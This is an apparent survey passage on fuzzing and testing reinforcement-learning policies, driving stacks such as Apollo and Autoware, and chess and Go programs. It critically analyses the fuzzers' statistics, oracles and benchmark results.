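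The results for behaviour cloning suggest that many gaps are small or accidental. A BC challenger is trained only to copy the policy under test, so it can outperform that policy only where the copy is imperfect. It nevertheless did so from an average of 1,341 starts per environment, more than half as many as BCQ. A small deviation can still have a large effect, such as preventing a robot from falling. He and colleagues do not report the sizes of the gaps or the number of bugs at a higher threshold.

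They also count only the starts where the challenger wins. Suppose a challenger is ten steps faster than the policy from half of all starts and ten steps slower from the rest. The two are equally good on average, but a long search will find thousands of bugs. Running the comparison in both directions would show whether the challenger is better overall or only from some starts.

Optimality bugs can overlap with crashes. In CartPole, a policy scores one point for each step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. The challenger can beat the tested policy only when the tested policy scores less than 500, which means it dropped the pole or ran off the track. Every optimality bug in CartPole is therefore also a crash, although the challenger may have crashed too, at a later step.

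Training, as He and colleagues define it, aims to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, but their test compares undiscounted sums. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 11 after 20 steps counts for only about 3.9, so a reward of 10 now is worth more. Delta would report a bug in a policy that takes the 10, even though that is the better choice under the training objective.

Many of the bugs are also near-copies of each other, because Delta adds every start that reveals a bug to its corpus, gives it high energy and mutates it again. MDPFuzz never adds crashing mutants to its corpus. To deal with the near-copies, He and colleagues grouped the tested policy's runs from the buggy starts by similarity, with a cutoff set as a fraction of the largest distance between clusters.

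| Environment | Bugs | Kinds of behaviour, strict grouping (0.10) | Kinds of behaviour, loose grouping (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 106 | 100 | 4 |
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 4 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 279 | 55 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,030 | 57 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,506 | 445 |

For a developer estimating how much work lies ahead, the 3 or 4 kinds of behaviour in MountainCar are more useful than the count of 3,752 bugs. In the other environments, the number of kinds depends heavily on how strict the grouping is. He et al. also used the challenger's better runs to retrain the policies. The results improved, which suggests that at least some of the gaps were worth closing.

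### When outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, a single win may be luck, so He and colleagues run each policy five times from every start and compare the rewards with a Mann–Whitney test. This test pairs each of the challenger's five rewards with each of the tested policy's five and counts the pairs, out of 25, in which the challenger's reward is higher. Delta reports a bug if the result is significant at the 5% level.

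If the two policies are equally good from a start, all 252 ways of ordering the two sets of rewards are equally likely (ignoring ties). Only 12 of them give the challenger at least 21 wins, the number needed for significance. The false-alarm rate is therefore 12/252, or 4.8%, so a search through 1,000 such starts would produce about 48 false bugs.

He and colleagues tried this on a version of Hopper with random wind and found an average of 87.8 bugs. They do not say how many starts Delta tested, but their results without wind give a rough lower limit. Without wind, Delta found 1,739 bugs in two hours with two runs per start, so it must have completed at least 3,478 runs. At ten runs per start, the same number of runs would cover about 350 starts, and at most about 17 of the 88 bugs would be false alarms on average. If Delta tested 1,850 starts or more, chance alone could account for all 88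 bugs.

With the same challenger and test, the other fuzzers reported 32.4 bugs (CureFuzz), 25.2 (GMT) and 24.6 (MDPFuzz). If they tested about as many starts as Delta, false alarms probably explain only part of Delta's total.

With only five runs per policy, a stricter significance level would not fix the problem. The usual correction for multiple tests divides 5% by the number of starts. Even if the challenger wins all 25 pairs, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%, so no result can be significant after the correction if there are more than 12 starts. Ten runs per policy would raise that limit to more than 9,000. Rerunning only the flagged starts with fresh random events would take less computation, and only about one false alarm in 20 would be flagged again.

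The test measures how often one policy beats the other, not which earns more on average, and more runs would not change that. Suppose the policy under test always earns between 3,190 and 3,200 points, while the challenger earns 3,201 in nine runs out of ten and falls in the tenth, earning 500. The challenger averages 2,931 points, but it has a 59% chance of avoiding a fall in all five runs, in which case Delta would report a bug in the policy under test, even though that policy earns more on average.

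### A blind spot that two policies share

Comparing two policies cannot expose a fault if both fail in the same way. The 3v policy brakes earlier than the policy under test, so it can expose some of that policy's faults. From (9, 4), it stops with 3 units to spare while the policy under test crashes. But both crash from (19, 6), even though braking at once would stop the car with 4 units left.

| After step | Policy under test (2v) | Reference policy (3v) | Braking at once |
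|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v = 6, d = 19 | v = 6, d = 19 | v = 6, d = 19 |
| 1 | v = 6, d = 13 | v = 6, d = 13 | v = 5, d = 14 |
| 2 | v = 6, d = 7 | v = 5, d = 8 | v = 4, d = 10 |
| 3 | v = 5, d = 2 | v = 4, d = 4 | v = 3, d = 7 |
| 4 | v = 4, d = −2: crash | v = 3, d = 1 | v = 2, d = 5 |
| 5 | | v = 2, d = −1: crash | v = 1, d = 4 |
| 6 | | | v = 0, d = 4: stopped |

Since 19 is more than 3 × 6, the reference policy keeps the car's speed unchanged for one step, and the car can then no longer stop in time. Both policies wrongly allow a braking distance proportional to speed, but the reference policy's larger margin hides the mistake at low speeds. Up to speed 5, the reference policy stops from every solvable start, so the comparison reveals every avoidable crash. Testing the reference policy only at these speeds would therefore not reveal its mistake. At speed 6 it crashes from half of the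 solvable starts, and at speed 7 and above it crashes from all of them.

A finer reward function can expose part of the fault. If each step before the crash earns one point, the reference policy scores higher from (19, 6) because it crashes one step later. But the same reward also flags (13, 6), where no policy could have stopped in time. An optimality bug from a start where both policies crash doesn't show that the crash was avoidable.

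Training the challenger on the tested policy's own runs probably makes shared faults more likely. The tested policy crashes from every start at speed 5, so the records contain no run in which braking at that speed prevented a crash, and they give the challenger little basis for learning to brake earlier. Knight and Leveson's programmers shared faults because they had similar gaps in their knowledge, while the challenger can pick up such gaps directly from the policy it is supposed to check.

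He and colleagues recognise that Delta will miss bugs if the crash search leaves parts of the state space unexplored, and advise using it only after thorough safety testing. Such testing would not help at speed 5, because a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. This policy keeps its speed at (11, 5), so even a test from every possible start would never record what happens when the car brakes there. Adding runs with some random actions, or runs from an unrelated policy, would help.

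A challenger's failure to win shows only that this challenger found nothing better than the policy. The policy may still be far from optimal. For example, a challenger that copied the policy perfectly would never win, however bad the policy was.

### Choosing reusable tests with several policies

Using several reference policies reduces the risk of a shared blind spot, since a start has to defeat all of them to go unnoticed. Betten and colleagues build their reusable test suites on this idea, with a method they call Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS). Most fuzzers look for starts that defeat one particular policy, and these may be useless for testing the next version. With m policies, MPTCS defines the difficulty of a start x as

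difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail from x) / m,

or 0 if all of them fail, since the start may then be impossible.

The table gives this score for five starts in the braking example, first with three policies that brake when d is at most 2v, 2v + 1 and 3v, and then with a fourth added that brakes when d is at most 4v.

| Start (d, v) | 2v | 2v + 1 | 3v | Difficulty with three policies | 4v | Difficulty with four policies |
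|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) | Stops | Stops | Stops | 0 | Stops | 0 |
| (9, 4) | Crashes | Stops | Stops | 1/3 | Stops | 1/4 |
| (10, 4) | Crashes | Crashes | Stops | 2/3 | Stops | 1/2 |
| (19, 6) | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes | 0 | Stops | 3/4 |
| (6, 4) | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes | 0 | Crashes | 0 |

With three policies, the solvable start (19, 6) gets the same score as (6, 4), from which no policy can stop. Adding a policy that brakes early enough makes (19, 6) the hardest test. A small set of policies is therefore most likely to miss the hardest tests.

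The choice of policies matters as much as their number. Including three near-copies of one policy means counting its peculiar faults three times, so those faults look common. A policy that fails from every start adds one failure to each, so it never changes the order of the tests that at least one other policy passes, but it still has to run from every candidate start. Betten and colleagues therefore call for strong policies that behave differently from one another.

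Each new policy also raises the highest possible score by less than the one before. The second raises it from 0 to 1/2, but the tenth raises it only from 8/9 to 9/10. The extra runs for every candidate start make sense if developers will reuse the suite, for instance to check each new version of a policy during training.

Betten and colleagues tested MPTCS in four environments and report that its suites exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single policy. A tester can use MPTCS to filter the output of any fuzzer, or make the difficulty score the goal of the search. A filter can only choose from starts the fuzzer has already found, so if the fuzzer searched for one policy's weaknesses, the suite will still reflect those weaknesses.

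## How the fuzzers compare under equal conditions

A fuzzer's developers usually run the experiment that compares it with other fuzzers, but Kang and colleagues had built none of the fuzzers they compared in 2026. In their tests on BipedalWalker, a corrected version of MDPFuzz found twelve times as many crashes as CureFuzz.

Kang and colleagues benchmarked five fuzzers: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, the diffusion method of Li and colleagues, and the quality-diversity search of Mazouni and colleagues. The baseline was random testing, which picks a new starting state each time. Each method ran for 12 hours per environment on the same server, with the settings recommended in its paper, and every run was repeated five times. The initial corpus held 10,000 seeds in MountainCar, 1,000 in BipedalWalker and 100 in CARLA. A crash counted only if a second policy completed the task from the same starting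 state.

The main measure is the number of unique crashes. Two crashes count as unique if their starts or trajectories differ. The table gives the average number per run and, in brackets, the share of tests that crashed.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
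| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| Diffusion method | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but quality-diversity search had the highest crash rate per test on BipedalWalker. Its rate there was 1.7 times that of MDPFuzz, but MDPFuzz still found more crashes because it ran 2.7 times as many tests (359,301 against 131,919).

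Random testing does well for the same reason. It came second in MountainCar and BipedalWalker and fourth in CARLA, and it beat CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz in all three. Under a time limit, a guided fuzzer finds more crashes than random testing only if its higher crash rate more than makes up for running fewer tests. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz had a 44% higher crash rate than random testing but ran 29% fewer tests, so it found only 2% more crashes. A study that omits random testing can't show whether its guidance was worth the computation.

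Kang and colleagues also report the average number of mutations per crash, which for MountainCar is about one for MDPFuzz and nearly 1,000 for the diffusion method. Their totals work out to 76 and 204 tests per crash, so they must be counting something other than tests here, perhaps the rounds of mutation between an original seed and the starting state that led to the crash.

### Equal time or equal numbers of tests

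Giving each fuzzer equal time is fairer for someone choosing a tool to run on a particular simulator, because the fuzzer's own calculations take up some of the time available. But it also favors efficient code and, as Mazouni and Gotlieb point out, makes the results depend on the hardware. Giving each fuzzer an equal number of tests is fairer for judging whether a method chooses good starts. It is also close to what matters in practice when each test is slow.

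With random testing, each test took about 18 seconds in CARLA and 0.1 seconds in BipedalWalker. Adding 0.2 seconds of calculation to every test would reduce the number of tests that fit in the same amount of time by about 1% in CARLA and two thirds in BipedalWalker.

The BipedalWalker ranking could therefore change with a slower simulator. Each test took about 0.23 seconds longer in quality-diversity search than in random testing, and about 0.02 seconds longer in MDPFuzz. If those delays and the crash rates stayed the same, quality-diversity search would find more crashes per hour than MDPFuzz once a run took more than about 0.3 seconds. Quality-diversity search mostly just looks up a cell in a grid, so its longer delay is surprising, and better code might remove much of it.

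The length of the time budget also matters. Kang and colleagues measure how quickly each method finds crashes by the area under its curve of total crashes against hours. Dividing that area by the final count gives the average time left in the run when a crash was found. In BipedalWalker, the average crash came after 6.0 hours with random testing, 5.5 with MDPFuzz and 4.6 with quality-diversity search. Quality-diversity search must have led random testing for part of the run before falling behind, so a shorter limit could have reversed their order.

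The published areas under the curve seem too small for fuzzers that stop early. CureFuzz found its 1,000 crashes in BipedalWalker within eight hours. Holding the curve at 1,000 for the remaining four hours would add at least 4,000 to the area, yet the published area is 1,474. Correcting this would not affect the leaders, but in MountainCar it would move CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz above the diffusion method.

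A budget counted in tests has to include every simulator run, including the extra runs MDPFuzz uses to measure sensitivity. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) combines a count limit with a time limit. Each guided method chose 100 starts and had a fixed time to search for each one, 5 seconds in two environments and 30 seconds in the third.

A fair comparison also needs a rule for counting set-up time. *SimFusion* (2026), which tests automated driving systems, measures time per validated failure. Its method takes 44 seconds per failure, or 62 with the one-time set-up, compared with 99 for a rival method, including the time to train a model. Leaving out set-up time favours any fuzzer that trains a model beforehand, although a tester who reuses the model can spread the training time over many runs.

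### Which MDPFuzz won

Kang and colleagues do not state whether the MDPFuzz they ran included the density estimate, but the speed of the tests strongly suggests that it did not. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz completed a test every 0.12 seconds. In tests by He and colleagues, the original fuzzer's calculations alone took 0.97 seconds per test, which would have limited it to about 45,000 tests in 12 hours. The rebuilt code may be faster, but when Mazouni and Gotlieb turned on the density estimate in their own version, the total time in this environment more than doubled. In the benchmark, by contrast, MDPFuzz took only 24% longer per test than random testing.

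The winner is therefore almost certainly the simpler fuzzer, which picks sensitive seeds and keeps mutants with lower reward. Its lead is further evidence for those two rules combined, but not for the density.

### How firm the ranking is

MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes in CARLA, with a relative standard deviation of 55%, or about 160 crashes. The number of tests it ran also varied, by 33%, compared with 0.3% for random testing. Four normal runs and one that stopped early would produce about that much variation.

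A rough t-test of MDPFuzz against random testing, based on the published averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.14 in CARLA and 0.17 in MountainCar. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) MDPFuzz has a clear lead only in BipedalWalker. The diffusion method has a more convincing advantage over random testing in CARLA than MDPFuzz does, with a p-value of about 0.015, because its five runs gave similar counts.

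Kang and colleagues nevertheless report that MDPFuzz was significantly better than every other method. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the runs of two methods, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks in favour of each method. With five pairs, the most extreme result is that all five favour the same method, and its two-sided p-value is

2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625.

No single environment could therefore have given a significant result at the 5% level. The paper gives one result per measure for all three environments together, so the test presumably pooled 15 pairs.

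If the test pooled the raw counts, BipedalWalker would dominate the result, because MDPFuzz led random testing by about 3,900 crashes there and by about 130 in each of the other two environments. The five BipedalWalker pairs would take ranks 11 to 15, which sum to 65 of the total 120. With 15 pairs, a result is significant at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple comparisons, if the losing side's ranks sum to 25 or less. MDPFuzz could therefore split the other two environments almost evenly, 30 to 25, and still win overall. A Mann–Whitney test, which doesn't need pairs, could have been applied to each environment separately, since five runs against five can give a p-value as low as 0.008.

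More runs would help most in CARLA. If the averages and spreads there are accurate, distinguishing MDPFuzz from quality-diversity search with 80% reliability would take about 37 runs of each. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) showed that too few runs can also mislead when comparing fuzzers for ordinary programs. On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. With one set of seeds on the same program, AFL was significantly ahead after 6 hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24. *SoK* (2024), a later review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats the 2018 paper's advice to run for 24 hours, plot the results over time and use enough trials.

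The counts in BipedalWalker are also less stable than their small standard deviations suggest. In a later experiment, Kang and colleagues report crash counts for the policy before retraining, again from 12 hours of fuzzing: 8,952 for MDPFuzz, 4,399 for random testing and 2,418 for quality-diversity search. The order is the same as in the main results, but the count for quality-diversity search is a third of the 7,330 reported there, and they do not explain the difference.

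### Unique crashes are not distinct faults

The definition of a unique crash excludes only exact repeats. Kang and colleagues defend it by noting that a car can hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, once through misjudgment and once through a slow response. But the definition also counts the crashes from (18, 4), (22, 4) and (26, 4) in the braking example as three, although they share one fault.

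Testers of ordinary programs can check such counts against bug fixes. Klees and colleagues applied later patches to a program they had fuzzed and recorded which crashing inputs each patch fixed. AFL had counted 57,142 of these inputs as unique based on their coverage, but nine patches fixed them all. AFLFast found many more "unique" inputs than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs. Grouping crashes by the function calls that led to them gave a count closer to the number of bugs, but still too high. It could also hide bugs, since about 16% of the groups for one bug also contained crashes from another.

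No patch can remove one fault from a neural network and leave everything else unchanged, so testers group similar failures instead. *Dynasto* (2026) reduces about 200 unique failures of a driving system to about 12 patterns, checked by watching recordings. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds three groups among 300 failures, then extracts a typical disturbance from each group and replays it. The replays reproduced failures in every scenario tested, which is better evidence for a real pattern than similarity alone.

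Counting groups of failures instead of individual failures can reverse a ranking of tools. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) compared two tools on a parking task. One found a median of 14.5 failures in 5 groups, and the other found 10 failures in 7 groups.

Kang and colleagues adopted these measures. Input diversity is the number of groups among the starts that led to crashes, and output diversity is the number of groups among the trajectories.

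| Method | MountainCar, input / output | BipedalWalker, input / output | CARLA, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| Diffusion method | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

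The paper's text lists SeqDivFuzz as having the highest output diversity in BipedalWalker, at 8, but in the table 8.0 is its input diversity and 2.0 is its output diversity. The significance tests also don't support SeqDivFuzz as the most diverse method. Input diversity doesn't differ significantly between any of the methods, and for output diversity SeqDivFuzz is in the lower group with MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, while random testing is in the upper group.

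Of the 36 averages in the table, 20 are exactly 2.0 with no variation between runs, probably because of the counting method. The procedure from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* first divides the failures into two groups, then tries larger numbers of groups. It accepts a larger number only if the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups are separated, rises by at least 20%. The score cannot exceed 1, so if two groups already score above 0.83, the count stays at two however many subgroups they contain. For example, robots that fall forwards and robots that fall backwards could form two such groups, each with several causes.

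To check the groups, Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes, two from each of two groups. In one group, both crashes were forward falls after unstable support at low speed. In the other, both were backward falls. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between crashes, but four crashes are too few to tell how often one group mixes several faults or one fault spans several groups.

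### Do different fuzzers find different faults?

Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the seeds from which different fuzzers produced crashes, and conclude that the fuzzers explore different regions. But if "seeds" means the exact starts of the crashing runs, chance alone would produce almost no overlap, because two fuzzers rarely generate the same 15 decimal numbers. If it means the seeds of the shared initial corpus, the result is hard to reconcile with CureFuzz's 1,000 crashes from 1,000 seeds in BipedalWalker. If each of those crashes had come from a different seed, CureFuzz's crashing seeds would have included those of every other fuzzer that used the corpus.

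Comparing two runs of the same fuzzer would show how much overlap to expect when the search strategy is identical. Pooling all the fuzzers' crashes and then grouping them would be more direct, because it would show which groups only one fuzzer reached. Kang and colleagues recommend pairing a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with one that seeks variety. The CARLA results give some support to that advice, because MDPFuzz found the most crashes there but had the lowest output diversity of the six methods.

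## Faults found in driving software and game-playing programs

The driving policies that MDPFuzz crashed in CARLA were each a single trained model. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware are open-source systems for real cars, and each is a stack of programs. The sensing layer reads the cameras and laser scanner. The perception layer turns these readings into a list of objects, the planning layer chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and the actuation layer issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. The planning layers tested here use hand-written rules, so a tester can often trace a failure to particular lines of code. This makes fault counts for these stacks more meaningful than crash counts for a neural network.

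### Collisions, traffic offences and standstills

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, tested two complete stacks in CARLA: Autoware, and the Behavior Agent that comes with the simulator. Their fuzzer starts from a trip between two points on a map and adds one thing at a time, which can be a vehicle, a pedestrian or an invisible slippery patch. It tries several mutations of each scenario and keeps the one with the lowest driving score:

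score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/m).

Here m is the shortest distance to another road user during the run, and c is a constant. A run fails if the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule (for instance by speeding, leaving its lane or running a red light), or stands still for 60 seconds without a legitimate reason.

DriveFuzz exposed 33 new bugs in simulation. To locate each one, Kim and colleagues replayed the recorded messages between the layers. They checked whether the sensors had read the scene accurately, perception had interpreted it correctly, the planner had found a feasible path, and the commands were appropriate.

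| Where the bug was | Autoware | Behavior Agent | CARLA itself | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 | – | 4 |
| Actuation | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Simulator | – | – | 3 | 2 |

When the paper appeared, the developers had confirmed ten of the bugs, eight in Autoware and two in CARLA, and were still reviewing the others.

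The replay matters because simulator bugs can also cause crashes. In one run, Autoware kept steering further left, but the car went wide and crashed into a building because CARLA had not applied the commands properly. An oracle that attributed every crash to the driving system would have reported this as a fault in Autoware.

Other bugs involve two layers at once. Autoware's perception layer measures the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and its planner also ignores the car's size. The error may do no harm on a straight road, but when the car turns at an intersection that another vehicle partly blocks, the edge of its bumper hits that vehicle. In one test, the collision happened only if the obstacle stood within a 66-centimetre range of positions. A test of either layer alone could easily have missed this bug.

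Four of the 17 planning bugs are more debatable. In these, another road user hits the car from the side or from behind, and Kim and colleagues count the car's failure to try to get away as a fault. The fuzzer limits the speed of other vehicles, for example to 20 miles per hour, to exclude collisions that are not the car's fault. But it does not search for a run in which the car avoids the collision, so the car may have been unable to avoid some of them. The developers had not confirmed any of the four bugs.

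*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) tested Apollo in a different simulator, LGSVL, by changing the routes and speeds of the surrounding cars. A run fails if the car touches another vehicle or a line it must not cross, or does not reach its destination. The fuzzer groups similar stretches of driving into clusters. It keeps a scenario if its sequence of clusters is unlike earlier ones, or if it came closer to a violation than the scenario it was mutated from. It found 16 distinct violations, and on average found 7.2 more than the best of three other methods. Failures to reach the destination are the hardest to interpret, because the surrounding cars might have blocked the only route.

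### Needless stops

Checking for standstills does not show whether a stop was needed. A car should stop for cardboard boxes that block its lane, but not for boxes beside the lane. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) built an oracle to distinguish such cases from what they call planning invariants. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, limits on the objects that the tester may add, and a decision that the planner must keep. For example, a car following its lane must not stop for static objects entirely outside the lane. This is a metamorphic relation, because adding something irrelevant to a scene should not change the right decision.

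Their tool, PlanFuzz, found that Apollo breaks this rule on narrow roads. Apollo kept a margin of 0.4 metres from every static obstacle, wherever the obstacle was. If two boxes lie just outside the edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates the usable width as

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked and the car stops permanently. Autoware's margin was 1.2 metres, so two boxes could stop its car on a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide.

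PlanFuzz searches for faults by measuring how close the planner's internal comparisons are to changing its decision. The planner keeps driving whether boxes leave a usable width of 2.8 metres or 2.2 metres, but at 2.2 metres it is much closer to stopping. An ordinary fuzzer that observed only the decision would get the same result from both. PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each fault with this guidance and 208 seconds without it. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the faults in 24 hours. However, Wan and colleagues ran this comparison from the recorded scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found the faults, which favours their tool.

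PlanFuzz found nine faults, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine can make the car stop permanently. In one, two parked bicycles near an intersection are enough to keep Apollo waiting at a stop sign, because the planner treats them as traffic that arrived first. In another, a car following closely behind prevents Apollo from changing lanes. PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position and size of every added object, so none of the nine can be a perception error. For the same reason, it cannot find faults that arise from perception and planning together, such as the bumper collision.

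Wan and colleagues checked all nine faults by hand and reproduced three in LGSVL with the whole stack running. They also tested Autoware's lane-following fault outside simulation. A team member drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park, and the team then ran Autoware's perception and planning programs on the recorded laser scans. Autoware detected both objects and wrongly decided to stop in every frame, though it never controlled the car. The other eight faults appeared only in simulation.

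Similar behaviour occurs on real roads. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a driverless Waymo taxi was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block its way. Because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, they suspect a planning fault, but they could not confirm it.

Only one of the nine faults is likely to be a simple programming mistake. The other eight come from rules or margins that are too cautious, and a smaller margin might cause collisions. The invariants are also easier to defend when the car stops permanently than when it only slows down. On the 2.7-metre lane, the car would have less than 30 centimetres to spare on each side, so a careful driver might well brake before passing the boxes.

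### Needlessly poor routes

A car can also reach its destination safely by a poor route. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, looked for this in Apollo 7.0, using a simulator that gave it perfect information about its surroundings. Their test has five steps:

1. Start from a scenario in which people have confirmed that Apollo takes the best route.
2. Add a vehicle or a traffic cone, or remove or replace one added earlier. Keep everything added out of the space that the car and the other vehicles occupied in the recorded run, in two-second intervals.
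3. Run Apollo in the new scenario. Discard the run if the car crashes or does not complete its trip.
4. Divide the map into squares of 2 metres and list the squares on the original route, C, and on the new route, C′.
5. Calculate |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|, the squares on both routes divided by the squares on either. Report a poor route if the result is 0.6 or less.

The grid allows for small deviations within a lane. Suppose both routes cover 50 squares. If the new route replaces 10 of them, the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67, and the run passes. If it replaces 15, the similarity is 35/65, or 0.54, and Decictor reports it. For routes of equal length, the limit is a quarter of the squares replaced, so Decictor doesn't report a short detour on a long trip. The comparison also ignores speed, so a car that drives very slowly along the best route passes as long as it arrives.

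Cheng and colleagues drove the car along its original route again in the new scenarios to check whether the route was still open after the additions. The car could still complete the trip in 97.9% of the scenarios. The replay works because the added vehicles follow fixed paths, whatever the car does. A successful replay provides a reference run, much as a second policy does, but it shows only that the old route is still possible, and another route may have become just as good.

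The researchers therefore judged each case themselves and counted it only if they all agreed that the new route was worse. The table gives average totals for six kinds of trip, with a four-hour search for each.

| Method | Poor routes reported | Unanimously judged worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Same additions, no guidance | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Random additions | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| BehAVExplor | 17.2 | 8.4 |

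The judges rejected about 39% of Decictor's reports. They accepted every report for plain lane following, but an average of only 1.1 of 5.8 for the trip where the automatic check did worst. Searching for crashes appears to be a poor way to find inefficient driving. Of seven fuzzers designed to find safety violations, BehAVExplor reported the most poor routes, but it did no better than random additions.

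About two thirds of the poor routes involved static obstacles. For example, Apollo overestimated how much of the lane an obstacle affected, or underestimated the gap between two obstacles. In one case, a car 2.1 metres wide avoided a lane 3.5 metres wide because of two obstacles near a junction exit. This looks like the same caution that PlanFuzz had found in earlier versions of Apollo. In another 21% of the poor routes, Apollo misjudged what other vehicles were doing or about to do. The cameras and laser scanner cannot have caused any of these faults, and all appeared only in simulation.

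### Contradictions in a chess program

Decictor needs people to confirm the best route in the first scenario. Nobody can do that for a program that plays chess better than any human. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead looked for pairs of evaluations that cannot both be right. Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

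- **Mirrored position:** exchange the positions of White and Black. The player with the same prospects as before should get the same evaluation.
- **Forced move:** when a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the expected result.
- **Recommended move:** playing the program's own choice should not change the expected result much, because the evaluation already assumes the best play.
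- **Rotated or reflected board:** without pawns or castling, the direction of the board makes no difference.

Suppose two positions have the same true value y, and the program rates them a and b. Whatever y is,

|a − y| + |b − y| ≥ |a − b|.

If a program gives a chess position and its mirror image different ratings, at least one rating is wrong by half the difference or more. For example, if the ratings are 0.6 and −0.2, at least one is off by 0.4 or more. A beginner can work this out from the rules of chess, without knowing who is winning or what the best move is. The comparison can't be used to tell which rating is wrong, and equal ratings can both be wrong.

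Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, enough to play at a superhuman level. The table shows how often its two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
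| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. These contradictions are faults in the program itself, because it plays the same game in the test as in actual use.

A wrong evaluation does not always lead to a wrong move. When only one move is legal, the program cannot choose badly, although the same error could affect its choice among earlier moves. The check that compares evaluations before and after a recommended move is the most likely to expose a bad decision. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%, because White could force checkmate.

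More search reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. When Leela searched 3,200 positions instead of 400, the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to look for contradictions on rotated boards. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of boards, compared with 0.01% for random boards. However, it found fewer differences above 0.05 overall than random testing did.

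The same checks found contradictory evaluations in Stockfish, another superhuman program. In its neural-network version, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.8% of forced moves and 0.9% of mirrored positions. These rates are much higher than Leela's, but the two programs' rates are not directly comparable because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily.

### Meaningless stones in Go

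In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and a stone placed deep inside settled territory usually changes nothing. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two such stones to positions from recorded games and checked whether four strong programs still chose good moves.

Unlike the symmetries of chess, the claim that a stone is meaningless needs evidence. Lan and colleagues checked it with KataGo, the strongest of the four programs, which they had search 800 positions. A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning by at most 0.1. The tested program failed if it had chosen a good move in the original position but, with the stone added, chose one that lowered the chance of winning by at least 0.5.

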